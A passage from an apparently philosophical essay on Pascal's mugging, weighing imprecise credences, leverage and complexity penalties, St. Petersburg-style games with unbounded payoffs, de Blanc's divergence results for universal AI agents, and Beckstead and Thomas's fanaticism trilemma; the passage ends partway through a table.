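But another of Rinard's examples shows that removing zero does not by itself restore the ability to learn. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and your interval for "all green" runs from 0 to 1. Each time you draw a green marble and put it back, the odds of "all green" grow tenfold under every function that gives it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. After four billion green marbles in a row, you should be confident that they are all green, but your interval still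 runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out the two endpoints doesn't help because, however many marbles you draw, the set contains functions that started low enough to remain close to zero.

Pascal would have the same problem with an interval that contains every number up to 10⁻¹⁴ except zero, because no feat by the mugger would raise its lower limit. To learn from such feats under Gamma-maximin, Pascal needs a floor, a positive number that none of his probability functions goes below. But with a floor, the mugger can get Pascal to pay by promising a large enough reward.

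Rinard's method can produce a lower bound above zero if Pascal can compare the mugger's story with an event of known chance. The probability that a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If Pascal is clearly more confident that the mugger's story is true than that the coin will do this, his lower probability is at least 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a promise of 1.3 × 10³⁰ days is enough to make him hand over his wallet. But it isn't obvious that he is more confident, even if the run is 1,000 heads instead of 100. Rinard's comparison works well with urns because everyone can see which draw deserves more confidence.

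Rinard doubts that a state of belief has exact endpoints. She allows that the intervals 0.00001 to 0.99999 and 0.000011 to 0.99998 could both describe the same person accurately, since each excludes only numbers that are definitely not the person's credence. That would leave Gamma-maximin without an exact threshold, but it wouldn't stop the mugger, who can take the smallest lower probability anyone proposes and promise more than enough to make paying worthwhile.

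Neiva agrees that the lower probability should not be zero, but rejects regularity as a permanent requirement because it conflicts with conditioning. An agent that learns some evidence for certain gives it probability 1 and its negation probability 0, although the negation is still logically possible. Neiva accepts regularity only for an agent's starting probabilities, and mainly when there are finitely many possibilities. Hájek and Jackson give an example of the problem when there are infinitely many. A radium atom might decay at exactly noon, yet the probability that it does is zero on the standard mathematical treatment.

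These examples refute regularity as a universal rule, but they don't help Pascal much. He has not learned that the mugger is lying, and the mugger's honesty is not one point on a continuous scale. Pascal would need some other reason to assign zero, and Duncan's objection would still apply.

### An infinitesimal lower end

Hájek and Jackson point out that an imprecise agent can satisfy regularity with an interval whose lower end is positive but infinitesimal. Every function in Pascal's set would then assign a positive probability to the mugger being honest. Pascal could still refuse every finite promise under Gamma-maximin, because an infinitesimal times a finite number is infinitesimal, and so less than the value of the wallet.

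An infinitesimal lower probability technically satisfies regularity but keeps most of the drawbacks of zero. Evidence with a finite likelihood ratio leaves infinitesimal odds infinitesimal, so Pascal still can't raise his lower probability to an ordinary number, and he still refuses Duncan's penny ticket. The mugger can also raise the stakes again. If the lower probability is 1/ω, where ω is an infinite surreal number, a promise of 2ω happy days has a lower expected value of two days, and Gamma-maximin requires Pascal to hand over a wallet worth one day.

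### Lowering the probability as the promise grows

The alternative is to keep l positive but let it depend on the promise. Bostrom's Pascal got into trouble by committing to one probability for every promise. Write l(V) for the lower probability that the mugger delivers V after promising it. Paying has a lower expectation of l(V) × V − c and refusing has an expectation of 0, so Gamma-maximin lets Pascal refuse every promise exactly when

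l(V) × V ≤ c for every V.

The probability must therefore fall roughly in proportion to the size of the promise. The table shows l(V) × V for three ways of setting l, assuming the wallet is worth one day.

| Lower probability | Promise of 10¹⁸ days | 10³⁰ days | 10⁵⁰ days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁰ divided by the square root of V | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
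| 1/(100V) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the middle row the probability keeps falling, but Pascal must still pay whenever the mugger promises more than 10⁴⁰ days. Some decline is easy to justify, because if the mugger's powers have a finite limit, the probability that they extend to V days must approach zero as V grows. But the probability axioms don't require it to fall as fast as 1/V.

In the last row, Pascal never has to give up his wallet, but he has to give up anything worth less than 0.01 days of happy life (about 14 minutes) if the mugger asks for it.

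### The leverage penalty

The best-known argument that the probability should shrink as fast as the stakes grow comes from the economist Robin Hanson, and *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) develops it. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. Suppose that at most 10 decisions of comparable importance settle any one person's fate, and that each passes through at most 10 people. Then at most 100 people can have a decisive role in each person's fate. Someone who decides the fate of X people fills X of these roles, so at most 100 out of every X people can be in that position. An agent that reasons as if it were chosen at random from everyone should therefore start with a probability of at most 100/X that it is in that position.

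Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It lowers the probability in proportion to the number of lives, as the condition above requires, but the constant is too large to stop the agent from paying. At 100/X, an offer to save X people is still worth up to 100 lives in expectation, which is far more than five dollars. The agent also needs to account for how unlikely the mugger's story is apart from its scale. If that multiplies the probability by 10⁻¹⁰, the offer is worth at most 10⁻⁸ lives, whether the mugger promises to save a billion people or 3↑↑↑↑3.

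If the mugger does something a million times more likely from an honest person than from a liar, the ceiling on the offer's value rises from 10⁻⁸ to about 0.01 lives, again whatever number he names. Yudkowsky found this an odd and unsatisfying state of mind, but he saw no better candidate than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty.

His main worry is a version of Duncan's. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰), and the victim refuses because of the leverage penalty. The mugger then tears open the sky to reveal a fiery portal. The victim still refuses, because overcoming odds of one in a googolplex would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence and the eyes deliver perhaps a million bits a second. The chance that the victim's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the scene is also greater than one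 in a googolplex.

A few days later, a physicist finds simple equations that perfectly fit everything known about dark energy. The equations imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. The victim has to reject the equations too, because if they were true, people alive today would have influence over all those lives.

The penalty causes less trouble at smaller scales. Yudkowsky estimates that the part of the universe we can reach could support around 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that only about 10¹¹ people have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of these early people is then roughly 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome. So the penalty still allows an agent to learn about ordinary large numbers, but for a sufficiently large number it has almost the same effect as a probability of zero.

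Some people accept this drawback. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that being extremely confident that the mugger is lying is the most promising way to justify refusing him, given the difficulties with other responses. It concedes that an agent whose prior penalizes large utilities could still take some long-shot gambles.

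The leverage argument also has a gap, because it concerns influence over other people, while Bostrom's mugger promises extra life to Pascal himself. Living a very long time doesn't obviously put Pascal in a rare position of power over others, so he needs some other reason to think that longer lives are proportionally less likely.

### Why complexity doesn't do the same job

A penalty for complexity does not provide that reason, even though larger claims often take longer to describe. Complexity priors were the source of the problem in Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Under such a prior, each extra bit needed to specify a story halves its probability, so a promise of V days is worth less than one day in expectation only if the mugger's story takes more than log₂(V) bits to specify.

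For Bostrom's promise of 10¹⁸ days, the mugger's story would have to take about 60 bits to describe, and a full specification of an Operator of the Seventh Dimension surely takes more. *Pascal's Muggle* makes the same point about a googol of lives, where 332 bits would be enough. For a googolplex, the story would have to take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a short program can generate a googolplex, and one not much longer can generate 3↑↑↑↑3.

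A complexity prior gives more probability to numbers with short descriptions, and those are the only enormous numbers a mugger can name on the spot. If every probability function in Pascal's credal set follows such a prior, his lower probability falls too slowly to offset the larger payoffs in the promises he is likely to hear. The prior would protect him if the mugger had to choose a payoff at random, because most numbers that large have no short description. An agent with such a prior may also lack well-defined expected utilities.

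### How much of the work imprecision does

So far only the lower probability has had to fall, which is enough for an agent to refuse promises under Gamma-maximin. For the agent to refuse threats, the upper probability must also fall, because Gamma-maximin uses it to evaluate them. Gamma-maximin requires Pascal to refuse every threat only if u(L) × L is always below c, where u(L) is the upper probability of a threat of size L. Maximality and E-admissibility likewise require him to refuse every promise only if u(V) × V is always below c.

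When this condition holds, imprecision has nothing left to do. Take any precise agent whose credence p(V) always lies between l(V) and u(V). Then

p(V) × V ≤ u(V) × V < c,

and the precise agent refuses as well. The falling probability stops the mugger, and an ordinary maximizer of expected utility could have used it without any credal set.

| What Pascal wants | Condition, for every stake | Must a precise agent inside the interval also refuse? |
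|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin requires refusing promises | l × V < c | No |
| Maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing promises and threats | l × stake ≤ c | No |
| Gamma-maximin requires refusing threats | u × L < c | Yes |
| Maximality and E-admissibility require refusing promises and threats | u × stake < c | Yes |

Imprecision therefore makes a difference only if l falls fast enough and u does not. This is hard to explain if the leverage argument is sound, because the argument then applies to every function in the credal set, and both ends of the interval should fall together. The most natural explanation is that Pascal isn't sure whether the argument is sound, so his set includes some functions that apply the penalty and others that don't.

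This doubt, which separates Pascal from a precise agent, is reasonable, and it protects him from promises under Gamma-maximin. But it also leaves him open to threats. If u stays at 10⁻¹⁴ under the functions without the penalty, he still hands over his wallet when the mugger threatens 10¹⁵ days.

### Long shots worth taking

A policy that refuses every mugger may also refuse gambles that sensible people would take. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers, each made in exchange for your pocket change. A warlord will release medicine if it snows in Los Angeles, and a shifty man promises to cast a spell that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have equal expected value and that you have comparable credence in each payoff, yet he would accept the warlord's offer and refuse the other.

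Probability intervals can separate these cases, which a rule that uses only a single probability and the stakes cannot do. Suppose each prize is worth 10¹² times the cost and your best estimate of each probability is 10⁻¹⁰. Weather records might support an interval from 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the snow, while your interval for the spell runs from 0 to 10⁻⁸. The warlord's offer then has a lower value of 50 times the cost, so all three rules require you to accept it. The spell has a lower value of zero, so Gamma-maximin requires you to refuse and the permissive rules allow you to. This is probably the strongest point in favor of imprecision in the whole dispute, because it makes the quality of the evidence matter as the intuition suggests it should.

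The advantage disappears if the lower probability depends on the stakes alone. To keep l × V below the cost in every case, you would have to give the snow a lower probability under 10⁻¹², whatever the weather records show, and you would then refuse the warlord too. A leverage penalty does better if it applies only to starting probabilities, since ordinary evidence can outweigh it when millions of lives are at stake. It gives the wrong answer only at scales like that of the dark-energy equations.

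Kaczmarek prefers to separate the cases by how much each would make you revise your picture of the world. Snow in Los Angeles, unlike a magic spell, fits that picture. He first considers letting an agent ignore any possibility that is far enough from its best model of the world, with distances averaged over rival models. But he finds that this can go badly wrong. In his example with three models and three possible events, the agent may ignore the two events whose models each have a credence of 49% and then treat the third as certain, although its model has a credence of just 2%.

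Kaczmarek's final proposal lets an agent ignore an outcome only if the models in which it occurs have, in total, a tiny share of the agent's credence. Because the agent doesn't give the outcome probability zero, evidence such as a hole in the sky could still change its mind. This answers the charge of dogmatism better than a lower probability of zero does. But a precise agent could adopt the same policy, and Kaczmarek leans toward permitting people to gamble on fantastic outcomes if they wish.

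Some long shots seem worth taking even though the evidence for them is poor. Rethink Priorities considers an asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless a missile knocks it off course. You can launch one at moderate cost, but you know only that its chance of success is between zero and 1 in 900 million. A missile isn't outlandish, but this interval, like the mugger's, runs from zero to a tiny number. Because the lower probability is zero, Gamma-maximin forbids the launch however many lives are at stake.

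Clatterbuck thinks this kind of case casts the most doubt on rounding down. Her best response is that an agent may choose which function to act on, and that here it should choose a higher probability because wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the Earth. But a mugger who threatens 10¹⁵ days of harm can make the same argument about losing a wallet. Clatterbuck finds rounding down more acceptable when remote possibilities pull in several directions, as they would if terrorists might steal the missile to steer the asteroid toward Earth. Applied to the mugger, this defense again relies on unseen rivals who reward or punish the opposite choice, and Pascal would have to know something about how likely they are before he could tell which end of his interval to use.

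## Payoffs without limit and infinite expectations

A mugger who promises a particular finite reward has to guess how large it must be to persuade the agent. One who promises an infinite reward, as Pascal's God does, faces the objection that infinite values make no sense. The mugger can avoid both problems by offering a gamble whose prizes are all finite but have no upper limit.

The best-known gamble of this kind is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713. In its modern form, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible result adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many results, so the expected utility is infinite. An agent that maximizes expected utility would give up any finite amount of utility to play, even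 though it has a 75% chance of winning 4 units or less.

Suppose the mugger offers to play this game with Pascal for happy days. If Pascal has a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the mugger will honor the result, the offer's expected value is 10⁻¹⁶ × ∞, which is infinite. The same is true for any positive credence.

Pascal could avoid an infinite expectation by arguing that the mugger's powers must have some limit, but only if he is certain of it. If an Operator can grant at most 10¹⁸ days, the game is worth only about 61 days, because doubling the limit adds one day to its value. If Pascal gives any positive probability to an Operator without a limit, the expectation is infinite.

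### A coin of unknown bias

Now suppose that Pascal trusts the mugger to pay but doesn't know whether the coin is fair. Let r be the probability that each toss lands tails, and suppose his credal set contains a function for every r from 0.4 to 0.6. The first heads comes on toss n with probability (1 − r)rⁿ⁻¹. In the sum that gives the expected prize, each term is 2r times the one before, so the sum is finite only when r is below one half. It then equals

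2(1 − r)/(1 − 2r).

| Probability of tails (r) | Expected prize in days |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 11 |
| 0.49 | 51 |
| 0.499 | 501 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Infinite |

The game has a lower expectation of 6 days and an infinite upper expectation. Gamma-maximin therefore requires Pascal to play at any price below 6 days and to refuse at any price above that. Maximality and E-admissibility also require him to play at any price below 6 days, but they permit him to play at any higher finite price, because one function that gives the game an infinite expectation is enough. They would permit this even if r could only approach 0.5 from below, without reaching it. Every function would then give the game a finite expectation, but for any price, some function would give it an expectation above that price.

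A precise agent that spreads its credence evenly over the values of r from 0.4 to 0.6 has an infinite expectation, so it must play no matter how many days it has to give up. The same is true if it spreads its credence evenly from 0.4 to 0.5, because the expected prize rises so steeply near 0.5. An imprecise agent using Gamma-maximin gives up at most 6 days to play, as if it were certain that r is 0.4.

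But the mugger can change the prizes. If he offers 3ⁿ days instead of 2ⁿ, each term is 3r times the one before. Since 3r is at least 1.2, the expectation is infinite for every r in the interval. Prizes of 2.5ⁿ days would also be enough. As long as the lowest value of r is above zero, some rate of growth makes every expectation infinite.

Pascal's doubts about the mugger's honesty don't change this unless his lower probability l is zero. If l is positive, an offer of 3ⁿ days has an infinite expectation under every function, so all three rules require him to pay whatever the mugger asks. The mugger doesn't need to know what l is. If l is zero, Gamma-maximin still requires Pascal to refuse.

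As before, a threat is worse for an agent using Gamma-maximin. Suppose Pascal will lose 2ⁿ days if he refuses to pay and the mugger is honest. If r ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the upper probability of honesty is positive, the lower expectation of refusing is minus infinity. Gamma-maximin then requires him to pay any finite price, even if l is zero. The mugger doesn't need to change the prizes this time, because the functions with r at or above 0.5 now determine the result.

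### When the expectations are all infinite

If Pascal knows that the coin is fair and trusts the mugger, the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expectation at any price. Gamma-maximin then ranks playing for one day and playing for a million days as equally good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) discusses a similar problem with Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game. The Petrograd game is presumably better, but its expectation is also infinite, so all three rules permit either game if they compare only these expectations.

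When r ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the St. Petersburg game has a lower expectation of 6 and the Petrograd game has one of 7, so Gamma-maximin requires Pascal to choose the Petrograd game. Maximality and E-admissibility still permit the St. Petersburg game, because both games have infinite expectation when r is 0.5 or more.

Troffaes and Bradley recommend first discarding any option if another never does worse and sometimes does better. That would remove the St. Petersburg game here. It wouldn't help if the two games used separate coins, since either game could then pay more. Pascal might be offered a game on one coin for a day and a game on another for a million days, and neither would always leave him better off than the other.

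Some gambles have no expectation. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The possible results contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expectation, and the sum approaches about 0.69 when the terms are added in this order. But the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, so adding the same terms in a different order can give any total, and nothing in the game makes one order correct.

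If r ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the Pasadena game has an expectation between about 0.69 and 0.88 days when r is below 0.5, and none when r is 0.5 or more. Gamma-maximin then gives no answer, because it needs the lowest expectation across the whole set and the game has no expectation under some of the probability functions. Maximality permits Pascal to give up any number of days to play, even a million, because refusing isn't better under *every* function. E-admissibility forbids him to give up more than about 0.88 days, since playing is then not the best option under any function. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore disagree about a choice between two options, as they did in Pascal's Wager when zero times infinity was undefined.

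This problem can spread to ordinary choices, because an option with any positive probability of leading to a Pasadena game has no expectation either. Some philosophers see this as a reason to hold imprecise credences. If an agent's probability of ending up in such a game ranges from zero to some positive number, the function that assigns it zero still gives the agent's options ordinary expectations, while the other functions mean that the agent hasn't ruled the game out. The agent would need a rule that lets it act on the first function and ignore those without expectations, and none of the three rules does this in general. It would also have to accept that no evidence can raise its lower probability above zero.

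### Comparing differences

One remedy is to subtract one option's payoffs from the other's before taking an expectation. The Petrograd game pays exactly one unit more than the St. Petersburg game in every state, so the difference has an expectation of 1, although each game's expectation is infinite. Maximality, as Troffaes defines it, already compares options this way, so it rules out choosing the St. Petersburg game when the Petrograd game is available on the same coin tosses. It also rules out giving up a million days for a game that Pascal could play for one day.

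Games on separate coins still can't be compared by the expected difference in their payoffs, because that difference can be arbitrarily large in either direction and, like the payoff of the Pasadena game, has no expectation.

An example in Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that the problem is more than the lack of a finite expected value. Let W be the payoff of a St. Petersburg game with a fair coin, and toss an additional "bonus" coin. Lottery X pays 1 if the bonus coin lands heads and 2W − 1 if it lands tails. Lottery Y does the reverse.

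| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | W | W |
| X | 1 | 2W − 1 |
| Y | 2W − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2W | 2W |

X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of paying 1, a 1/4 chance of paying 3, a 1/8 chance of paying 7, and so on. W's prize at each of these probabilities is one unit larger, so W seems better than either. It stochastically dominates both, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of payoff and is more likely to reach some levels. But X and Y together always pay exactly as much as two copies of W.

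Russell concludes that stochastic dominance conflicts with Separability, the principle that adding the same background prospect to two options never changes which is better. The background may depend on the same coin tosses as the options, as it does here. If W is better than both X and Y, Separability implies that two copies of W are better than X and Y together. But the two combinations have identical payoffs, so neither can be better. The conflict bears on fanaticism because one of the main arguments for it relies on Separability.

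Adding one unit to every payoff of X and Y illustrates a related result from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. Each new lottery has exactly the same chances of the same prizes as W, but together they always pay two units more than two copies of W. If an agent's fair prices for swapping W for each new lottery are coherent, they must add up to 2, so they can't both be zero. The agent must therefore prefer at least one new lottery to W, even though all three offer identical chances. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that this conflicts with the usual theory of expected utility, in which an agent cares only about the probabilities of the prizes.

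### Prices for unbounded gambles, and other repairs

The difficulty also affects the mathematics behind the rules. The statistician Bruno de Finetti interpreted an expectation as a fair price, which he called a prevision. In Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, a lower prevision is roughly the highest price an agent would pay for an uncertain payoff. But as *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020) explains, Walley considered only payoffs that stay within fixed limits. Troffaes's definitions of the decision rules also assume such limits, so strictly speaking they don't cover the St. Petersburg game.

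In *Lower Previsions for Unbounded Random Variables*, Troffaes and de Cooman extend Walley's theory to allow infinite lower previsions. They propose conditions for an agent's prices to avoid a sure loss and to be coherent. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) extends de Finetti's theory so that an agent can gamble even when some of its fair prices are infinite.

Theories of this kind allow the game with a biased coin to have a lower price of 6 and an infinite upper price. But they don't by themselves determine which game Pascal should choose when both have infinite lower prices.

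Surreal numbers can break some of these ties. In one example from Chen and Rubio, two coin tosses each pay an infinite amount ω on heads. On tails, one pays 10,000 and the other pays nothing. The two gambles have the same expectation under ordinary infinite arithmetic, but with surreal utilities the first is worth 0.5ω + 5,000 and the second 0.5ω. This works because each gamble has finitely many outcomes. Chen and Rubio's theory does not yet cover infinitely many states, so it can't evaluate the St. Petersburg game.

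A more radical remedy is to stop relying on expectations. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes that rationality requires an agent only to reject stochastically dominated options. This gives the right answer about the Petrograd game even when it uses a separate coin, because stochastic dominance depends only on the chances of each payoff. It also lets Pascal refuse to pay for a St. Petersburg game, since paying will sometimes leave him worse off than refusing.

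The rule of rejecting only stochastically dominated options seems too weak on its own, because it permits almost any attitude to risk. Tarsney answers that an agent who cares about the total value in the world is usually very uncertain how much value already exists. He shows that enough of this uncertainty makes many options with higher expectations stochastically dominant. This happens less easily when an option's advantage comes from a tiny probability of an astronomical payoff, so the agent can follow expected value in most ordinary decisions and still decline the mugger's offer. Tarsney assumes precise probabilities, but an imprecise agent could adapt the rule by rejecting an option only when another dominates it under every probability function in its credal set.

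### Infinite expectations without a mugger

An AI agent could face this problem even if nobody offered it a gamble. The reasoner in Yudkowsky's mugging gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, including environments with enormous amounts of utility. De Blanc (2007) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that a simple agent of this kind with a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if that function is bounded.

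De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes what happens. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every computable rule that determines what the agent perceives from what it has done.
- A computable function sets a positive lower limit on the probability of each such environment, based on the program that describes it.
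- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and it is "computably unbounded" from above. For any level of utility, there is some finite series of perceptions from which a program can establish that utility will exceed that level.

Under these assumptions, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

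The proof uses a sequence of numbers, B(n), that grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it. If all programs are listed in order, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. If a computable function stayed above B(n) from some point on, then for some n, one of the first n programs could use that function to output a number larger than B(n), which contradicts the definition. For each n, some environment provides utility of at least B(n), and its probability shrinks no faster than some computable function of n. For infinitely many n, the utility is therefore large enough to make up for the low probability, and the environment adds at least 1 to the expectation.

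More evidence doesn't help, because however much the agent has observed, infinitely many of these environments fit its observations perfectly and differ only in what happens next. Conditioning on the observations never makes those environments less likely.

De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, or consider fewer environments. Its utility function could be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a series of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility has no limit but every policy has a finite expected utility. The simplest option is to bound the utility function.

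A credal set doesn't avoid the problem if every probability function in it meets the theorem's conditions, because the theorem then applies to each function separately. If utility is unbounded above but bounded below, every policy has an infinite expectation under every function. Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility then permit every policy, including paying the mugger and refusing. If utility is unbounded in both directions, no policy has a defined expectation under any function.

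A credal set does better only if some of its functions violate the conditions, perhaps by giving some computable environments zero probability or by making probabilities fall faster than any computable limit. If utility is bounded below, Gamma-maximin has finite values to compare as long as one function in the set gives every policy a finite expectation. That function plays the same role as r = 0.4 does in the St. Petersburg game. But a precise agent that held only that function would also have finite expectations.

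Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show how a universal prior can be read as a credal set. Some of the programs behind the prior stop making predictions, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance, whereas researchers have often interpreted it as the chance that the agent dies. Their credal set contains every way of distributing the missing probability among the possible futures, and for bounded utilities they value a policy by its lowest expectation across the set.

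This doesn't escape de Blanc's theorem, because the missing probability doesn't cause the infinite expectations. Every function in the set gives each possible future at least as much probability as the original prior did, so the environments in de Blanc's proof still contribute too much for the expectations to be finite. Wyeth and Hutter's agent avoids the problem because they require its utility function to be continuous, which in their setting also makes it bounded.

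### Fanaticism and infinite payoffs

Some of these problems arise even for theories that don't use expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory must give up one of two attractive principles:

- Outcome-outcome dominance: if option A would turn out at least as well as option B whatever happens, A is at least as good as B.
- Prospect-outcome dominance: if A is better than every possible outcome of B, A is better than B.

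For any prize x₀, a fanatical theory implies that there is some prize x₁ so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain. There is also some x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble gives a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on. By outcome-outcome dominance, the whole gamble is at least as good as any one of these chances on its own. Since the 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, the 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on, the gamble is better than every prize it could yield. By prospect-outcome dominance, it would then have to be better than itself.

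Before playing either of two separate gambles of this kind, the agent has no reason to prefer the second. Once it has played the first, however, it would rather play the second than keep the first result, whatever that was.

Gamma-maximin avoids this conflict in the St. Petersburg game with a biased coin. It values the game at 6 days, which is less than any prize of 8 days or more. But when the coin is known to be fair, the lower expectation is infinite and the conflict returns.

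Beckstead and Thomas also argue that fanaticism leads to what they call infinity obsession, the view that any positive chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite payoff for certain. Under a fanatical theory, for any sure finite payoff and any positive probability, there is some finite payoff that is better at that probability than the sure one. An infinite payoff at the same probability is at least as good as that finite one, by outcome-outcome dominance. If "better than" is transitive, the chance of an infinite payoff is therefore better than the sure payoff.

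Beckstead and Thomas's principle of eventwise dominance leads to stronger conclusions. It says that A is better than B overall if A is at least as good when some claim is true and better when it is false. An agent that accepts this will give up any finite consolation prize for a slightly higher chance of an infinite payoff. It will also prefer any chance of playing a gamble like the one above to any guaranteed finite payoff, even though the gamble's prizes are all finite. The mugger exploits this preference when he offers Pascal a St. Petersburg game.

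To show how strange infinity obsession could be, Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that an infinite payoff is impossible. These descendants can use their resources to build an excellent but finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search, and continue even as their hopes of success fade.

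The two aims may often coincide, since a flourishing civilization would be more likely to find an infinite payoff if one exists. But Beckstead and Thomas still object to the reasons that follow from infinity obsession. On that view, your main reason to avoid smoking might be not that lung cancer is awful, but that living longer gives someone more time to discover how to provide you with infinite value.

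They also point out that the probability of an infinite payoff will often be imprecise, and worry that almost any option would then be permissible. Under maximality, this happens whenever some functions in the credal set assign an infinite payoff a higher probability under one option and others assign it a higher probability under its rival, provided that the agent prefers a higher chance of the payoff. No finite difference between the options can then settle the choice.

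Gamma-maximin does give our descendants an answer, but the answer depends entirely on whether their lower probability that the search will succeed is zero. If that probability is zero, they must build the utopia. If it is positive, they must keep searching, and no finite series of failures will reduce it to zero as long as success remains possible.

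## A chain of gambles with known chances, and the impossibility results

Fanaticism can arise even when every payoff is finite and you know every probability, so it does not depend on a mugger whose honesty is in doubt. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a chain of trades. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². Each new ticket multiplies the years by 10 and cuts the probability of receiving them by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you die that night holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

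| Ticket | Years | Probability | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1.9 × 10⁻²² | about 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Each trade looks too good to refuse because it multiplies the prize by 10 at almost no extra risk. But an agent that makes all of them gives up a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death.

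### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of gambles has at least one of these properties:

- Fanaticism: any sure payoff is worse than any positive chance of some large enough finite payoff.
- Timidity: however strictly one defines a slight fall in probability, there is a payoff x and a slight fall from p to q such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
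- Non-transitivity: some gamble A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Take any sure payoff x and any positive probability p. A finite number of slight falls takes the probability from 1 to p, and at each step some larger payoff makes the new gamble better than the last. If betterness is transitive, the final gamble is better than getting x for certain. Since x can be as large and p as small as we like, the theory is fanatical.

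Beckstead and Thomas point out that it doesn't help to posit a threshold that the falling probability approaches but never crosses. Once the probability is close, one slight decrease brings it to the threshold and another takes it below.

The same argument works for bad outcomes, such as years of suffering. A theory that is fanatical about these ranks many years of certain suffering as better than a tiny chance of sufficiently many more years. A threat mugging exploits this ranking.

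### Why imprecision does not stop the devil

Suppose the devil's tickets depend on coins and dice that you know to be fair. Any given ticket then has the same probability under every function in your credal set. The last ticket is about as likely to work as a fair coin is to land heads 72 times in a row.

Each ticket's lower and upper expectations are then equal, so Gamma-maximin selects the ticket with the highest expected utility. Maximality and E-admissibility do the same, because an option that is best under one probability function is best under all of them. If every year of life adds the same utility, each trade multiplies the expected utility by 9.99, so all three rules require all 50,000 trades.

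Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory based on expected value is fanatical exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper limit, and timid exactly when it has one. When the chances are known, replacing one probability function with a set of them doesn't change this. An agent can avoid fanaticism only by bounding its utility or discounting small probabilities, and both make it timid.

A defender could reply that imprecise credences were meant only for claims like the mugger's. Clatterbuck, for example, deliberately exempts known chances from her case for rounding down. The reply is fair, but it limits what the defense can explain. An agent of this kind would refuse the mugger but would pay the same amount for a ticket in an honest lottery with the same tiny odds and a large enough prize. Swapping a year of life for the last ticket seems terrible, even though nobody in the example has misjudged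 any evidence.

### When the devil's odds are uncertain

Now suppose you don't know how much each trade lowers the probability. If each trade multiplies it by s, ticket n works with probability sⁿ and gives an expected (10s)ⁿ years. If your credal set contains a function for every s from 0.05 to 0.999, the expectations are as follows.

| Ticket | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
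| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 99.8 |
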